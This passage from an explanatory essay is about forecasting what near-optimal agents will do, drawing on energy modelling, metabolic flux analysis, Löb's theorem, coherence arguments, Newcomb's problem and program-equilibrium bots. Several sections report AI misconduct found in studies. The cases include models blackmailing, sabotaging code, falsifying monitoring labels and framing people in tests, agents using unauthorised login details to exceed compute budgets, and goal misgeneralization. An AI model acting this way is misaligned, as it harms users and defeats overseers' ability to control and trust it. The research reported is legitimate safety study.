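Even at 10% extra cost, the system needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind power, about two-thirds of the amount in the cheapest system. It also needs some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid, but not batteries. Some of these requirements depend on the constraints the researchers set. Hydrogen storage is necessary only when the system can't use gas-fired power stations, and a system that cuts emissions by 80% instead of 100% can avoid strengthening the grid for 2% extra cost.

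Neumann and Brown also looked for the system with the least new transmission capacity at 10% extra cost. It still includes up to 15 gigawatts of capacity on a link between northern and southern Germany, which they describe as a no-regret investment. But another system within the same budget might leave out the link and build more lines elsewhere. To show that the link is necessary, they would have to minimize the capacity of that link alone, as Dubois and Ernst did for individual lines in their own model.

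Future technology costs are also uncertain. Neumann and Brown (2021), in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, therefore solved more than 50,000 optimization problems with different costs for wind, solar power, batteries and hydrogen storage. They concluded that keeping the total cost within 8% of the minimum seems to require around 600 gigawatts of wind power, over 30% more transmission capacity and some long-term storage. The evidence for long-term storage is weaker, because a quarter of the cost assumptions, in which batteries were exceptionally cheap, required none within that 8% limit.

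The two studies differ on which kind of wind power is easier to replace. In the 2019 study, the system could leave out onshore wind for 4% extra cost and offshore wind for 7.5%. In the 2021 study, it could very probably leave out offshore wind for at most 4% extra, but could rarely leave out onshore wind even for 8%. Both studies found that the system needs a lot of wind power of one kind or the other. A forecast of "onshore or offshore wind" would have held under both studies' assumptions, while a forecast of either one alone might not have.

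Even that forecast applies only to systems made from the technologies in the model. Neumann and Brown note that the 2021 model leaves out nuclear power, biomass and geothermal energy, among others. A country with cheap nuclear power might need much less wind.

Showing that a target is affordable is easier than showing that it is necessary. In *Little to lose*, van Greevenbroek, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) modelled how much hydrogen Europe could make from water using electricity, in 216 scenarios with different assumptions about carbon storage, imports and other uncertainties. Producing 25 million tonnes a year by 2040 kept costs within 10% of the minimum in every scenario with current biomass supplies and the expected pace of transport electrification. They needed only one good system per scenario to show this. With 5% extra cost allowed, the least and the most hydrogen that Europe could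 produce in 2050 differed by 38 million tonnes on average. A predictor who knew only that the system was near-optimal could therefore say little about how much hydrogen it would produce.

Requiring a plan to do well in several possible futures leaves fewer plans to choose from. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned investments for an industrial energy system in Germany without knowing future energy and carbon prices. They accepted only plans whose cost stayed close to the lowest possible cost in every price scenario. The best plan was never more than 2.2% above that minimum, whereas plans made for a single scenario could be up to 30.9% above it in another. Any feature shared by all near-optimal plans for one scenario is also shared by the plans that do well in every scenario. But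 the set of accepted plans grows quickly as the allowed cost above the minimum increases. At 3.5%, the possible amounts of each technology already ranged about 60% as widely, on average, as at 10%.

### Measuring what the search has missed

Researchers also want to know which combinations of technologies are possible, so they search the near-optimal set in many directions. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, point out that most search methods don't measure how much of the set they have missed. Their method tracks an inner region that contains only near-optimal systems and an outer region that provably contains all of them. Each step enlarges the inner region, shrinks the outer one, or does both, until the gap is as small as the user wants.

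If any system in the inner region lacks a feature, the feature isn't shared. If every system in the outer region has the feature, it is shared, even though the search hasn't found every near-optimal system. An earlier method called ORACLE gave the same guarantee, but by its 94th step it took over eight hours to decide where to look next. G-ORACLE never took more than seven seconds to decide in any of its 247 steps.

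The guarantee doesn't show that a real power system will be near-optimal. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites a study that found past costs in the UK were 9% to 24% above the minimum. So a forecast for a real country may be too confident if it allows only 10% slack.

### What a cell needs to grow

Biologists use a similar method, called flux variability analysis, to find out which chemical reactions a cell needs. They list the reactions the cell can carry out and assume that it makes each substance as fast as it uses that substance. They require the cell to grow at some fraction of its maximum rate, and calculate the lowest and highest rates at which each reaction can run. If the lowest rate is above zero, every cell that grows that fast uses the reaction.

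*Escher-FBA* gives an example from the bacterium E. coli. Near maximum growth, one step in breaking down sugar must run at between 15.44 and 16.68 millimoles per gram of dry cells per hour, so the cell can't grow that fast without it. A reaction in a side route called the glyoxylate shunt can run at any rate from 0 to 2.64, so the cell may or may not use it.

Slack makes a large difference here too. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Metabolic Network in the Hyperthermophilic Archaeon* (Ulas, Riemer and colleagues, 2012) models a microbe that lives in volcanic hot springs. At maximum growth, 294 reactions could each run at only one rate. When only 95% of maximum growth was required, that number fell to 209, and the number of reactions with noticeably flexible rates rose from 79 to 352.

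Real cells may need much more slack than that. *Estimating Metabolic Fluxes Using a Maximum Network Flexibility Paradigm* (Megchelenbrink, Rossell and colleagues, 2015) compared models of E. coli and yeast with measurements and found that the cells grew at only 60% to 80% of the calculated maximum. Requiring maximum growth narrows the possible reaction rates to 10–30% of their original range, while requiring only the measured growth leaves 50–70%. One explanation is that microbes give up some growth to switch more easily to other food. If so, they may be closer to optimal for a goal that the model leaves out.

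Biologists can test whether a gene is necessary by deleting it and seeing whether the cell still grows. *A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12* compares predictions with experiments for 1,445 genes. With a core list of substances that a cell needs to grow and a broad definition of an essential gene, the model predicted that 212 deletions would stop growth on glucose, and 12 of those predictions were wrong. With a larger list and a narrower definition, 118 of 245 such predictions were wrong. The method's reliability therefore depends heavily on what its users count as necessary, with an error rate of about 6% in the first case and 48% in the second.

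Some of these mistakes resemble the truck. *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data* examined mutants that grew well although a different model had predicted they couldn't. Several lacked genes for making vitamins or similar substances. Adding these substances to the modelled environment corrected many of the errors, which suggests that the mutants were getting them from a source missing from the model.

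Models can also make the opposite mistake of including an alternative that doesn't work. *Gap-filling analysis of the iJO1366 Escherichia coli metabolic network reconstruction* describes cells that died after a gene deletion even though the model contained a backup enzyme or pathway. The cell may not have switched on the backup gene, or the backup may have been too slow. A predictor using such a model would wrongly conclude that the cell could survive without the deleted gene.

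### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI system that builds a more capable successor can't list everything the successor might do. Arbital explains that the builder therefore has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions, which should appear only "inside quantifiers", expressions such as "for every". Instead of checking one action after another, the builder tries to prove something like this:

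for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

This covers actions the builder could never have thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection, a term it takes from Fallenstein and Soares (2015), and cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) for some simple models of it.

The difficulty is in proving the statement. Suppose that the builder and the successor use the same mathematical system, and that each acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. The builder might reason as follows:

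1. If the successor takes an action, then the system proves that the action is safe.
2. If the system proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So any action that the successor takes is safe.

To justify step 2, the builder has to use the system to prove that the system's own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem states that if such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", then it can already prove P. A builder that could prove step 2 for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including obviously dangerous ones. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The builder can use a stronger system to show that a weaker one is trustworthy, but then each successor has to use weaker mathematics than the one before.

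Trusting the successor without a proof doesn't help. *Embedded Agency* describes agents that trust their future selves for no reason and put off a task forever because they always expect to do it later. It also notes that existing results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable score rather than the best one.

Limits on computing power don't remove the obstacle. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The result also lets agents that can write proofs about each other cooperate without having identical programs.

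More recent work looks for ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies an agent that changes itself only after verifying the change. It finds that self-reference creates a gap in the verification that better tests can't close. The gap closes only if the agent considers a finite number of changes and limits the computation it uses to evaluate them, which brings the problem closer to a solved game.

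To use this approach on a real system, a predictor also needs evidence that the system checks its actions and that its definition of "safe" excludes the right things. Passengers learn both about a driver from experience, but past experience may not help much with a system that can do things no earlier system could.

### Options that nobody listed

Designers sometimes learn that their list of options was incomplete only when a system uses one that wasn't on it. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit board to produce a regular oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own. An engineer who had listed every known oscillator design would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the circuit needed certain components.

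Trained systems have done similar things. The programs that attacked KataGo won by a method that its developer hadn't prepared it for, and the agent in the RSIGym experiments found login details that gave it more computing power than its budget allowed. Arbital notes that an AI less capable than people can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people have trouble exploring, and suggests that most stories about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

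The predictor might not recognize a solution even after seeing it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house in summer. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't see why a sketch of an air conditioner would work, because they wouldn't know the physics. They would have been wrong to forecast that any good plan would need cold water, ice or shade, but right to forecast that heat would have to leave the house.

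Open-ended domains make such mistakes more likely because anything in the world might become part of a plan. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, and a planning program has a fixed list of actions. By contrast, an agent with internet access and money can hire people, buy equipment or write new software, and each of these creates further options. If the predictor looks for a good plan without the feature and finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find such a plan if it existed.

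Suppose a predictor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a plan exists. If it does, a thorough search of a familiar domain might have a 90% chance of finding it. A failed search then lowers the probability that the plan exists to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

In an open-ended domain, the same amount of work might have only a 20% chance of finding the plan. A failed search then lowers the probability only to 44%. If the agent is much more capable than the predictor, the chance of finding the plan may be lower still, and the predictor would learn almost nothing from failing to think of an alternative.

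## Which goal the system is near-optimal for

A proof that every good plan has some feature doesn't help a predictor who has the wrong goal in mind. If every good way to deliver the parcel involves charging, the predictor can expect the delivery robot to charge, but only if delivering the parcel is the robot's goal. A prediction can fail because the system isn't good enough at its goal, as when KataGo lost to unusual attacks, or because the system is very good at pursuing a goal the predictor hasn't thought of.

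### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for turning any policy into an optimal one. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. The goal is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 point at every step. No policy can earn more, so it is optimal.

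Suppose the delivery robot spins on the spot for ten steps. By this recipe it scores 10, and a policy that does anything else at even one of those steps scores at most 9. At any slack below 1, every near-optimal policy spins for all ten steps. The policies do share this feature, but it is useless as a forecast because the predictor had to know that the robot would spin before writing down the goal. Knowing that a system is an optimizer doesn't help predict its behavior until something limits which goals it might have.

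In the discussion of Shah's post, a reader suggested that an agent that constantly twitches might gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah replied that the agent isn't trying to maximize its twitching. Motors wired to a random number generator won't acquire anything, even though their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but proposes excluding such empty goals by attributing a goal to a system only if the goal predicts its behaviour more concisely than a plain description would. A goal doesn't help predict the twitching robot, because "it twitches again" already does so perfectly, but "he wants to win" is far shorter than a list of Kasparov's moves.

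*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypotheses about a program's path through a small gridworld: that the program is an agent heading for some square, or that it is a device following some fixed rule. The probability of the agent hypothesis was 0.9999 for a program that headed competently for the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

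### Coherence arguments

Some researchers have tried to limit the possible goals by arguing that a capable agent's choices must be consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

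The argument is that advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses like this, and that an agent can avoid them only by maximizing expected utility, the average score of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
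- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that losses don't appear in this theorem. Other theorems that researchers cite either concern only beliefs or assume completeness from the start. Separate arguments about trades link losses to the axioms, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

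Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, their preferences are incomplete. They might then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule that they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows it keeps the album after the first swap. The rule prevents the loss and never requires them to act against their preferences.

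A predictor can't measure slack for such an agent, because the agent's options have no single ranking and so no best value. The predictor can still forecast that the agent won't turn down the egg with the dollar and end up with the egg alone, but not whether it will take the album.

Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, also doubts that advanced AI would satisfy all the axioms. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid any risk, however small, of a terrible outcome, but this isn't a sure loss. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those in the fruit example, yet companies survive fierce competition. Being open to a sure loss matters only if someone is able and willing to exploit it. Removing every such weakness takes effort that developers could put into improving other abilities, such as detecting fraud.

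Even an AI that satisfied the axioms might have almost any goal. The fruit trader could want a cherry at one moment, a banana at the next and an apple after that. Bales concludes that competitive pressure may push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, but useful predictions also require evidence about what they value.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Several goals can earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so developers may not be able to identify a system's goal from what they rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there.

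Their best-known example is CoinRun, the game in which the program ignored the coin once researchers moved it away from the end of the level. A predictor who took the coin to be the goal would have forecast the program's behavior correctly on every training level and incorrectly after the move. A forecast that the program would get past obstacles and enemies would have stayed correct, because both seeking the coin and running to the end require it. A predictor who can't tell which of several goals a system has can therefore still forecast what the near-optimal policies for all of them share.

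"The end of the level" did not quite describe the program's goal either, because the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the program ran through it all 114 times it got there, but its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall.

In another game, the program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the program still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

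Varying the coin's position in training fixed the mistake in CoinRun, even when the positions covered only part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed throughout the last 20% of the level, and the program learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that even systems trained the same way can perform differently. They trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones.

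All 50 networks belong to the near-optimal set for the training task, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary. A test on data similar to the training data can show that a network belongs to this set but can't distinguish it from the other members. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for any behaviour that ordinary test scores don't guarantee.

### Language models in new situations

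Language models train on much more varied material than a program that plays CoinRun, but their developers face the same problem. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that they assume good behaviour in training situations will carry over to real ones, and will survive when the model gets a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act on its own. The paper cites a study in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in tasks where it had to act.

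*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 to a similar gap. Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar scenario it fell back on patterns from its original training text and acted like an AI in a dramatic story.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

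A very different dataset, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well with 28 times less text. Training on it also improved the model's results on a broader assessment, whereas training on imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits. A predictor who sees a near-zero rate of blackmail therefore needs to know whether the developers trained the model on scenarios like the test.

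OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effect of training weakened with distance from the training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three to solve maths, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

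On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In chats, the two that had read documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. In agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers caution that other documents, or more of them, might work better. Kutasov and colleagues did get lasting improvements from documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

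In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, could begin to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that this spread has limits. Before the harmful training began, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal activity on each test prompt was to its activity on the training prompts. The less similar the activity was, the less likely the prompt was to produce misbehaviour afterwards. Measuring this similarity is therefore a way to estimate in advance where training will have an effect.

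Training on good behaviour can generalise widely, but it can also leave open which values a model learns. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on identical examples of good behaviour and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

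In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers. Case studies like these show that such behaviour still occurs, but not how often. Thorstad's doubt about shutdown experiments applies here too, since behaviour in one kind of situation may be a poor guide to behaviour where much more is at stake.

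### Agents that care how they act

A predictor can be right about the result an agent wants and still miss its preferences about how to achieve it. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is to deliver the parcel, but every trip that includes charging loses some points. The best trip without charging is still worth 66.

| Points lost by charging | Best trip with charging | Best trip without | Forecast at slack 5 |
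|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 66 | charges |
| 20 | 76 | 66 | charges |
| 30 | 66 | 66 | none about charging |
| 50 | 46 | 66 | doesn't charge |

A mild dislike doesn't change the forecast, but a strong one reverses it. For any dislike from 25 to 35 points, the predictor can't forecast either way. But at slack 5 the robot takes one of the two roads in every row, because the ice is always at least 6 points worse.

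In general, suppose that doing without a feature costs c points when the agent cares only about results. If the agent also dislikes the feature itself by k points, doing without it still costs at least c − k. Every near-optimal policy therefore has the feature if

ε < c − k.

The predictor needs only an upper limit on k, not the agent's exact attitude. At slack 5, a predictor who is sure that the robot dislikes charging by less than 25 points can still forecast that it will charge.

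Developers try to make k large for some means. Kutasov and colleagues describe training meant to make Claude refuse blackmail even when blackmail would help it complete its task. If the training works, a predictor who considers only the task will wrongly expect blackmail whenever it is the most effective plan.

### Agents that stop at good enough

An agent may also be a satisficer, which accepts any result that meets a fixed standard. If the delivery robot accepts any trip worth at least 60 points, its slack is 96 − 60 = 36. All six trips qualify, so the predictor can forecast only that the robot will set out. If the robot picked one of the six at random, it would charge half the time. With a standard of 80, only the three trips with charging qualify, so the predictor can again forecast that the robot will charge.

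Greater ability may make a satisficer harder to predict, because new options can only reduce what its acceptable policies have in common. Suppose a new bridge makes a trip worth 150 points possible. At slack 5, all of a maximizer's near-optimal policies now cross the bridge, but a satisficing robot with a standard of 60 still accepts all six old trips as well as the new one. If it could also get 70 points by asking the customer to collect the parcel, the predictor couldn't even forecast that it would set out.

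The agent that stopped after 12 hours with 59 of 60 answers correct behaved as though it had such a standard. It could also have been a maximizer that saw little chance of improvement, or a poor judge of when to stop.

### Does training on hard tasks produce agents that pursue results?

Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training removes the strange goals Shah's argument depends on. Developers grade AI systems on later results. A policy that runs in circles wastes time and energy, so it gets poor grades even if running in circles is optimal for some odd goal. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah's conclusion. Grace uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

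Another participant agreed that training could have this effect but said that the claim needs a separate argument. The coherence arguments show at most how an agent that cares about outcomes will behave, not that an AI will care about outcomes. The participant imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who would leave easy profits everywhere because they would rather make the prices spell out funny numbers than finish with the most money. Someone else answered that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded consistently. The same could happen to AI systems if developers keep only those that get results.

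However, selecting agents for a result doesn't always produce agents that want that result. Langosco and colleagues give the example of humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants but who care more about food and love. They also cite work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute for it. The program that hoarded keys was capable and pursued a result, but not the one its designers rewarded.

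A system can also pursue results within narrow limits. One reader of Shah's post observed that chess and Go programs became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the computer to free up memory. Another reader described how such a program might do this by accident. If a very wide search used up the memory, the operating system might close other programs, and the extra memory would then improve the program's play. This hypothetical example needs no knowledge of the world outside the board.

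The evidence from language models is mixed. If training on problems with checkable answers made models pursue results by any means, we would expect their behaviour to get worse during training. In OpenAI's experiment, behaviour improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude's behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the agents that took cryptocurrency and used login details without permission did so to complete their tasks. OpenAI's experiment also used mostly self-contained problems, and Alparslan and colleagues noted that such problems give a model little direct reason to acquire resources.

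Shah now thinks powerful AI systems are more likely to be goal-directed, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks looks like a more promising way to build them than it did in 2018. But Shah still doesn't think it is clear that this kind of training produces goal-directed systems.

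## When the forecast affects the agent's choice

An agent may know that someone is predicting it, and may gain or lose by acting as predicted. Suppose a thief predicts where the delivery robot will go and waits there, and the robot loses 3 points if it meets the thief. If the robot knows where the thief is, it can compare its best trip past the thief with its best trip that avoids the thief.

| Where the thief waits | Best trip past the thief | Best trip avoiding the thief | What the robot does |
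|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 93 | 95 | takes the south road |
| South road | 92 | 96 | takes the north road |
| Both roads, with an accomplice | 93 | 88 | takes the north road anyway |
| Charger | 93 | 66 | charges anyway |

Without the thief, the south road is only 1 point worse than the north road, so the robot gives up 1 point to save 3. Avoiding the charger would cost it 30 points, so it charges and accepts the loss. The cost of doing without a feature is therefore also the price of proving a forecast of that feature wrong. If this cost is c, and the agent loses t points when it has the feature as predicted, every near-optimal policy still has the feature if

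ε < c − t.

This is the same condition as for an agent that dislikes the feature by t points. The thief can announce that the robot will charge without making the forecast false, but announcing which road the robot will take causes it to take a different one.

If the robot doesn't know where the thief is, it can toss a coin to choose a road. It then averages 94 points whichever road the thief picks, and the thief guesses right only half the time. A robot known to always take the north road would get 93. An agent with nearly tied options can hide its choice among them with almost no loss in score.

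A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a customer goes to meet the robot on whichever route they expect it to take, which saves the robot 3 points, and the robot knows which route they expect. If they expect the south road, that road is worth 98 points and the north road 96, so the robot goes south. If they expect the north road, it goes north. But if they expect the ice, the robot still takes the north road, because the ice is worth only 91 even with the customer's help.

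Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, mention economists who think that some currency crises happen because investors expect a currency to fall and sell it, which makes it fall. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who warned that it is very hard to tell such a crisis from one that would have happened anyway.

### Newcomb's problem

The most famous problem of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A player sees two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one.

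A predictor has forecast the player's choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The player knows all this, and nobody can now change the contents of the boxes.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

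Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out. The 99% figure comes from later versions of Newcomb's problem, such as the one Donovan uses in the lecture *Causal vs. evidential decision theory*.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that the player would be happiest to learn they had taken. It treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. A player who takes one box has probably found the million, and a player who takes both probably hasn't. The expected amounts are:

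- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes, rather than by what it is merely evidence for. The player can't affect what is already in the closed box, so the probability p that it contains the million is the same for either choice. The closed box alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

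A predictor who knows which theory the player follows can often predict the exact action. An evidential player gives up $979,000 by taking both boxes, and a causal player gives up $1,000 by taking one. At a slack of $500, each has only one near-optimal choice. At a slack of $2,000, the evidential player still takes one box, but the causal player might take one or both.

Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a being from another planet with advanced technology. But a predictor doesn't need to simulate the player's brain. It is enough to know the player's decision theory, how much the player cares about money, and how accurate the player thinks the predictor is. The accuracy can be quite low. If the predictor is right with probability a, evidential reasoning favours one box when

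a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which is true for any a above 0.5005.

This calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player. If 99% of players take one box, a predictor who always expects one box is right 99% of the time, but every player who takes both gets $1,001,000. Evidential reasoning would then also favour taking both, because the player's choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the closed box.

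Whether a player gains or loses by proving the forecast wrong also depends on the decision theory. If the predictor expects one box, a player who takes both gains $1,000 by causal reasoning but expects to lose $979,000 by evidential reasoning. If the player can see the million in the closed box, however, taking both is no longer evidence that the box is empty, so evidential reasoning favours it too. The predictor must therefore keep the forecast hidden to be right when it predicts that an evidential reasoner will take one box.

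Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes the case for taking one box as the fact that people who do so tend to end up rich. Defenders of taking both reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that leaving $1,000 behind can't put a million in the box. *Two-boxing is irrational* favors taking one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) rejects both theories as inaccurate accounts of the problem's causal structure.

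So a predictor who knows only that the player is rational can't tell what the player will do. It would help more to know which of the two arguments the player finds convincing, or what the player did in similar cases.

### Programs that prove what other programs will do

Computer programs can predict each other by reading each other's code. The standard example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does, so the usual forecast is that both will defect.

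Now suppose that each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one of two copies makes both defect. A program could instead run the other's code to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which doesn't run the other program. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. In fact they cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, the same result that makes it hard for an AI system to trust its successor. The argument goes as follows:

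1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, and each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but doesn't need one to defect. This rules out mutual defection, which may seem equally consistent because two FairBots that found no proof would both defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect.

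The same reasoning can produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It looks friendlier than FairBot, but two copies defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs. Finding a proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. A player who switches from FairBot to a program that defects therefore gets 1 point instead of 2 against another FairBot.

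Critch compares this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so causal reasoning suggests that each FairBot should print "defect" and collect 3 points. But no program can get 3 points against FairBot, because if a program were going to defect, FairBot would have found no proof that it would cooperate.

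FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

### How far proofs can reach

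The original FairBot can search for a proof forever. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. Nobody knows how large k has to be, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) confirms the cooperation result with the proof checker Lean. The proof shows that a large enough k exists but doesn't calculate it.

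They also worked out that when FairBot plays its mirror image, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects.

Even experts can be wrong about programs only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", and stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when k, its limit on proof length, is large enough. If the program finds the proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the if-then statement is trivially true. A proof of the statement would therefore guarantee that the statement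 is true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

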